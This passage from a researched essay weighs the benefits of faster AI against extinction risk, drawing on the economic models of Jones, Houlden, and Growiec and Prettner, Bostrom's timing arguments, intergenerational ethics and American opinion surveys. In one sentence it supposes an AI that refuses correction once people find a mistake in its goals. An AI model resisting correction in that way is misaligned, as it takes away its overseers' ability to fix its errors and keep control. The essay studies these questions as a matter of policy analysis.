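If *γ* is 2 or 3, halving the death rate matters far more than replacing fast growth with unlimited consumption. Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change how long people can expect to live.

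The same formula can separate the two benefits. If *γ* is 2, faster growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9%. Halving the death rate with no extra growth would justify about 26%, and both together would justify 29%. In this model, the lives lost to delay are therefore a much stronger argument against it than the lost growth.

That support depends on how many deaths AI would prevent. If AI raised growth to 10% but lowered the death rate by only a tenth, the limit would be just under 10%. In this calculation, as in Bostrom's model, the death rate falls as soon as people start using AI.

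Jones also considers giving the future more weight. If *γ* is 2 and AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, this lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because with a fixed birth rate, fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and the model counts all the extra people. In another example, where the number of births each year is fixed and the population settles at a new level, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

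### If people can wait

Jones compares using AI with never using it, but one can also use his assumptions to calculate how much a delay must lower extinction risk to offset the benefits it forgoes. Suppose *γ* is 2 and AI has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If AI's only benefit is raising growth to 10%, a year's delay must lower that risk by about 0.16 percentage points. If AI would also halve the death rate, the delay must lower the risk by about 0.6 points. Both figures assume a pass-through of 1.

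In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an online summary and extension of the paper, Tom Houlden (2024) changes the simpler model so that the economy keeps growing by 2% a year without AI. People then have less reason to accept the risk of AI. With *γ* just above 1, 10% yearly growth with AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

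Houlden next considers a six-month pause before people use an AI that would bring 30% growth. Safety work during the pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. He finds that the pause can raise the value of the future by up to 3.3% if the curvature is low, but does slight harm in most other cases.

Houlden's finding that the pause does harm is hard to reproduce from the assumptions he describes. With *γ* at 2 and a discount rate of 2%, people should run the AI for about two and a half years. Waiting six months reduces the value of the future by about 0.05%, while cutting the yearly risk to 0.9% raises it by about 0.25%, so the pause does good overall. In August 2025, Houlden reported that he had found an error in his code for a related question, the best length of pause. Under the new code, some pauses are worthwhile that the original had missed.

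### Paying for safety

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it less dangerous. The paper begins with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people it infected. Many experts think AI is at least as likely to kill us.

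The value of a statistical life leads to a similar conclusion. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. Over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year if the money removed the whole risk.

Safety spending might not work well, so Jones builds a model in which it can remove only part of the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, and spending can eliminate at most half of that risk. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower it only to 0.75%. The best plan is still to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

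Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and how well spending reduces the risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, even with no weight on future generations. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did too little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones said the US should probably spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

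Jones doesn't claim that 4% of GDP was the right amount to give up, and the comparison with Covid-19 has limits. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York points out that the virus was clearly killing people and that the costs of stopping it were well defined. He suggests climate change as another comparison, and puts American spending on it at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP.

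Slowing AI for safety also means slower economic growth. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, losing 1% of one's income for life is about as bad as a one-off 0.17% risk of death. In the rapid-progress scenario from the survey of economists, delaying AI by a year lowers later output by about 1.4%. To make up for that loss, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.23 percentage points. Under Acemoglu's much lower growth forecast, a reduction of about 0.01 points would be enough.

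Those figures leave out patients who would die because a cure came late. Slowing AI might delay a cure, while hiring more safety researchers doesn't. So the argument for spending 8% of GDP on safety doesn't by itself justify a delay that costs 8% of GDP.

### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, are far more cautious than Jones. They imagine a planner deciding, for humanity's benefit, whether to build AI that can do every job better than people. The AI would raise economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%. At a curvature of 2, the limit falls to about 0.001%. Jones accepts a risk of 4.9% at that curvature, in return for much slower growth.

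The main reason is the level of consumption at which life becomes worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner set it at subsistence, the least a person needs to survive. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level. They appear to have measured consumption in dollars and set subsistence at one dollar a year.

On that scale, people today already have 99.5% of the highest possible utility if the curvature is 1.5, so AI can hardly make them better off. In Jones's model, they have 86% if the curvature is 2. Growiec and Prettner's assumptions imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million, whereas the value of a statistical life implies $250,000. Their limit would rise from 0.28% to about 6% if subsistence were a hundredth of today's consumption, and to about 16% if a year of life were worth six years of consumption. Growiec and Prettner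 vary the curvature, the growth rate and the discount rate, but not the subsistence level.

They also consider later dangers, such as an AI that begins with good goals but refuses correction when people discover a mistake. If the yearly risk keeps rising as AI makes people richer, the planner never builds AI at a curvature of 1.5. If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner builds AI only if people would survive for at least 196 years.

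Finally, Growiec and Prettner's main results assume that AI does not lengthen people's lives. They agree that AI would be more worth the risk if it prevented deaths, but think it might also create new dangers, such as deadlier pathogens. They compare building AI with never building it, so 0.28% is not a limit on the risk people should accept after a pause.

Both models imply caution about growth only if the curvature is above 1, and Lashkari disputes that it is. Richer people pay more to avoid a risk of death, and the size of the increase is evidence of the curvature. He cites studies in which a 10% higher income raises the value of a statistical life by 5% to 10%, which implies a curvature of only about 0.3 to 0.8. Utility would then have no ceiling, and unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that many economists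 use a curvature above 1. Growiec and Prettner cite other studies to support their choice of 1.5.

These studies cover people whose incomes differ by ordinary amounts, so we can't use them to work out what a thousandfold rise in income would be worth. When *γ* is 1 or below, the answer depends on how much such a rise is worth.

### What the models leave out

Both of Jones's models, like Bostrom's simplest one, treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree.

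The models also assume the planner knows the probabilities. Lashkari notes that people may want extra protection when they don't know how large a risk is, and that they learn more about the danger as they use AI. Acemoglu and his fellow economist Todd Lensman have shown that adopting a new technology gradually can be best when its harms are uncertain.

Utility in these models depends on consumption and survival, which leaves out much of what people care about. Lashkari lists mass unemployment, concentrated power and the loss of fulfilment through work as possible catastrophes that needn't kill anyone. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly objects that growth models don't specify much of what would make life good after AGI. Including the harms Lashkari lists would lower the acceptable risk, while including benefits such as an end to chronic pain would raise it.

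There is also no planner. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people may be unusually willing to gamble. In Gilson's interview, Jones says that even a cautious company may keep racing because it believes its rivals would be less safe. It could accept a risk it would reject if it were deciding for everyone.

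## Whose lives count: the old, the young and future generations

A year's delay in AI would affect people differently. An 80-year-old with heart failure might lose her only chance of a cure. A healthy 10-year-old will probably live to see advanced AI either way, so she has more to gain from a safer launch than from an earlier one. The delay would make little difference to people who might live thousands of years from now, but they would never exist if AI wiped out humanity.

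A person-affecting view, like the one in Bostrom's timing model, counts only people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, possible future people count too, so extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of eight billion people. Bostrom has written influential papers based on each view, and they reach different conclusions.

### Ten trillion lives a second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each person lived about a century, humanity would forgo more than ten trillion lives for every second of delay.

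His larger estimate assumes that minds could run on computers. A computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take perhaps 10¹⁷. On this estimate, each second of delay forgoes about 10²⁹ lives.

These numbers seem to make speed more important than almost anything else, but Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the future lasts *T* years, a delay of *D* years loses about *D*/*T* of it. Reducing the probability of extinction by *f* saves about *f* of it, so the delay is worthwhile if:

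*f* > *D* / *T*

If *T* is a billion years, lowering the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of 10 million years, which is roughly Bostrom's figure. A one-year delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by one in a billion. For people alive today, the highest break-even reduction was 0.76 percentage points, more than seven million times as large.

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside make a similar reply to people who warn that humanity loses a galaxy with each year of delay. They answer that if we go extinct, we could lose the cosmos. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, so one a year is a very small loss. But they also want developers to go slowly until existential risk is negligible, such as below 0.001% a century. That threshold is too strict if safe AI would remove the other dangers in Ord's table, which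 add far more than 0.001% risk in a single year of waiting.

The impersonal case for patience also depends on not discounting the future. If well-being counts for 1% less each year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, however long the future lasts. To be worthwhile, the delay would then have to lower the risk by about one percentage point. Bostrom thinks his conclusion survives some discounting, but at 1% a year a delay would be no easier to justify than it is for the sake of people alive today. Utilitarians usually refuse to discount well-being, because pain is no less bad when it comes later.

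In *The standard case for delaying AI*, Barnett argues that Bostrom's reasoning fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. A large enough asteroid would leave nobody to build a future, but AI that killed everyone might still fill the galaxies with its own civilisation. If AI minds mattered as much as ours, that civilisation would preserve most of the future's value. He suspects that people who find this outcome uniquely terrible are favouring their own species.

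Commenters replied that AI might not be conscious and probably wouldn't care about the things that make a future good. Barnett answered that we know too little to say whether an AI civilisation would be better or worse than a human one. But the case for safety would survive if it were even slightly worse on average. Suppose a future run by AI is worth 90% as much as one run by people. A one-year delay would then have to lower the risk by only one in a hundred million to be worthwhile. Barnett's argument works only if the AI future is worth almost exactly as much as the human one, or more.

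### Does ordinary morality serve only the living?

Bostrom's 2003 paper already contained the idea behind his timing model. On a person-affecting view, he wrote, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each living person. That would be a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. But if technology might vastly extend the lives of people now alive, they would need it to arrive before they died. Someone who cares only about them would then have to balance speed against safety.

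Bostrom's 2026 paper works out that balance for AI. He had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but the paper was getting too long, and he says he may never write that part.

Barnett comes closer than Bostrom to treating the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks ordinary people and governments already put the living first. They argue mainly about today's problems, borrow money that later generations will have to repay, and burn cheap fossil fuels despite decades of warnings about the climate. People also save little and have fewer children than they used to. He further objects that the impersonal view gives eight billion real people almost no weight next to 10²³ possible ones, and he rejects any morality that treats them as negligible.

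Habryka replies that governments plan to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries. He also imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives out a happy life. He is confident that almost any politician would call this a catastrophe, even though nobody would die early. Bostrom answers that governments spend far less on nuclear waste than on comforts for people alive today.

Both could be right, since people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care a good deal. Falling birth rates are weak evidence either way, because a couple with one child may care very much about the world that child will grow old in.

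A 2019 study by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people find extinction uniquely bad. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Fewer than a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. Barnett cites this as evidence that most people don't find extinction uniquely bad. But about half judged the step to extinction worse when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and about three quarters did when told that survivors would have a very good future. So people seem to care about the long-term future when they think about it, but they don't usually do so unprompted.

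Extinction could also harm the living in ways a count of life years leaves out. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do would lose its point if we knew humanity would soon die out. A cancer researcher has a reason to work on a cure she won't live to see, but only if there will be patients to use it.

Person-affecting views also lead to puzzles, the best known of which is the non-identity problem. A pause on AI would change when people meet and conceive, and therefore which children are born. After a few generations, almost everyone would be someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. Suppose a rushed launch leaves people in 2150 with hard lives that are still worth living. They can't say the launch made them worse off, because without it they would never have been born. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives us no reason to protect them.

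The puzzle is just as awkward for opponents of delay. A patient who dies in 2150 because a pause delayed a cure also wouldn't have existed without the pause. On the strict view, delay can harm only people who would exist either way.

Impersonal views have their own difficulties. Derek Parfit pointed out that if we judge populations by their total well-being, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than billions of very happy people. He called this the repugnant conclusion.

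Habryka concedes that if he gave future people no weight, he would probably still want to slow AI somewhat, but less forcefully, and he would oppose some of the measures he now supports. He also warns against making a habit of ignoring future people. If people accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year to get benefits sooner, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving a century. Defenders of speed can answer that they want to take such a gamble only once, since nobody would need to repeat it after a successful launch.

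### An 80-year-old and a 10-year-old

Even if only living people count, their interests conflict. Imagine an 80-year-old and a 10-year-old in the United States. Suppose launching superintelligence today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would reduce that to 18%. For simplicity, assume that anyone alive after a successful launch gets a very long life.

| | 80-year-old | 10-year-old |
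|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying within a year | About 5% | About 0.01% |
| Chance of surviving a launch today | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of surviving the year and a later launch | 77.9% | 82% |
| Fall in risk that would justify the wait | 4.2 points | 0.008 points |

The older woman should want the launch now, while the girl should want to wait. Under Bostrom's basic assumptions, with safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the girl would do best to wait more than 25 years, until the risk was about 1%, and the older woman would almost certainly be dead by then.

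One of these two people loses about as much from a year's wait as the other gains. But the world has roughly two billion children under 15 and fewer than 200 million people over 80. At American death rates, everyone younger than their early seventies gains from waiting a year in this example. Fewer people would gain if safety research went more slowly. If a year of it lowered the risk by only 0.2 points, only those younger than their early forties would gain.

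Family ties make these interests less selfish but don't remove the conflict. Bostrom expects people's concern for their grandchildren to roughly cancel out their concern for their parents.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this view favours an earlier launch, because sick and old people have little time left to wait, and poor or miserable people have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. If the 80-year-old's interests count double because she has so few years left, launching now is clearly better for the pair.

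One objection is that poor countries have young populations, and young people can wait longer. Bostrom replies that although this narrows the gap, people in poor countries can still expect fewer remaining years of life on average than people in rich ones.

Another objection is that the 80-year-old is better off because she has already lived 80 years. Bostrom answers with the example of two patients, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose. The 10-year-old has lived less, but he doesn't seem to have a stronger claim to it. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. In rich countries, people around 80 may have the shortest expected lifespans, because younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. Comparing lifespans would then favour the old, and an earlier launch.

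Both patients in the example would otherwise die at the same age, so it leaves out what makes a launch dangerous. If a launch fails, the girl dies at 10. If the launch comes a year too late for the older woman, she dies at 80. Someone who gives priority to people whose lives actually turn out worst should worry most about the girl, which favours waiting. Bostrom instead decides who is worse off by how long people would live without AI.

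Another view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", is that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which the philosopher John Harris discussed in 1985 and the economist Alan Williams developed in 1997. But fair innings is mainly about fairness, so if most people lived to 500, a fair share would be much longer than 70 years, while a full life on the "full cup" view would still be about 70.

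On the full-cup view, the 80-year-old has little to gain from a longer life. The 10-year-old has 60 years left to fill, and at American death rates she can expect to live about 56 of them without AI. After a launch with a 20% risk of killing her, she can expect about 47, even if AI then protects her from ageing. The launch could still be worthwhile if it made those years much better, but the best launch date would be considerably later.

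Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If AI restored people's health and their friends were still alive, he sees no reason why the years after 70 should be worth less. He cites a study in which most hospital patients aged 80 and over valued their time highly. More than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

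### What people say they want

Americans consistently tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center asked about its pace in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), YouGov asked for The Economist in late May and early June (YouGov, 2026), and AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults in late September (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

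| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | "Too quickly": 63% | "At about the right pace": 19% | "Too slowly": 2% |
| YouGov | "Too quickly": a majority at all ages | "About the right pace": 22% | "Too slowly": 1% |
| AP-NORC | "Too fast": 64% | "About right": 27% | "Too slow": 8% |

In Pew's survey, another 16% weren't sure.

How long people can expect to live doesn't explain the survey results by age. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned about the pace than people over 60, as one would expect if the young have more to lose from haste. But YouGov found a small difference in the other direction, with 28% of adults under 45 satisfied with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults.

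Young people may be thinking about work more than survival. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Gen Z, people born from about 1997, were the most pessimistic about AI cutting jobs. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes to AI have cooled most among young adults. Still, in Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026), more voters under 30 said AI had helped them (45%) than harmed them (28%). Older people worry about work too. A 58-year-old truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main fear was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

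Surveys in 2025 came closer to asking about a trade-off. In a Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed even with fewer rules. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, reported that 64% of them thought superhuman AI should never be built or should not be built until it was proven safe, and 5% supported fast development without regulation.

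None of these questions mentioned patients who might die waiting for a cure. Someone who calls AI "too fast" might change her mind if she thought the delay would shorten her life by ten years, or might want a much longer delay if she thought AI had a 20% chance of killing her. Bostrom also notes that people's answers can differ from their interests because they may misjudge the risks or benefits, care about their grandchildren or future generations, or say what they think sounds respectable. Caring about grandchildren isn't a mistake, though, so a survey can also reveal a concern that a calculation of life expectancy leaves out.

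The surveys also cover only Americans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. That fits Bostrom's claim that poorer people have more to gain, but the question was about products and services, not the pace of AI or extinction risk.

Many people may not want the main benefit in his model. In 2013 Pew asked Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. 38% said yes and 56% said no, although 68% thought most other people would want them. Some might change their minds if a treatment restored their youth. But an 80-year-old who doesn't want to live to 120 has much less reason to hurry, even if she is unlikely to survive a long delay.
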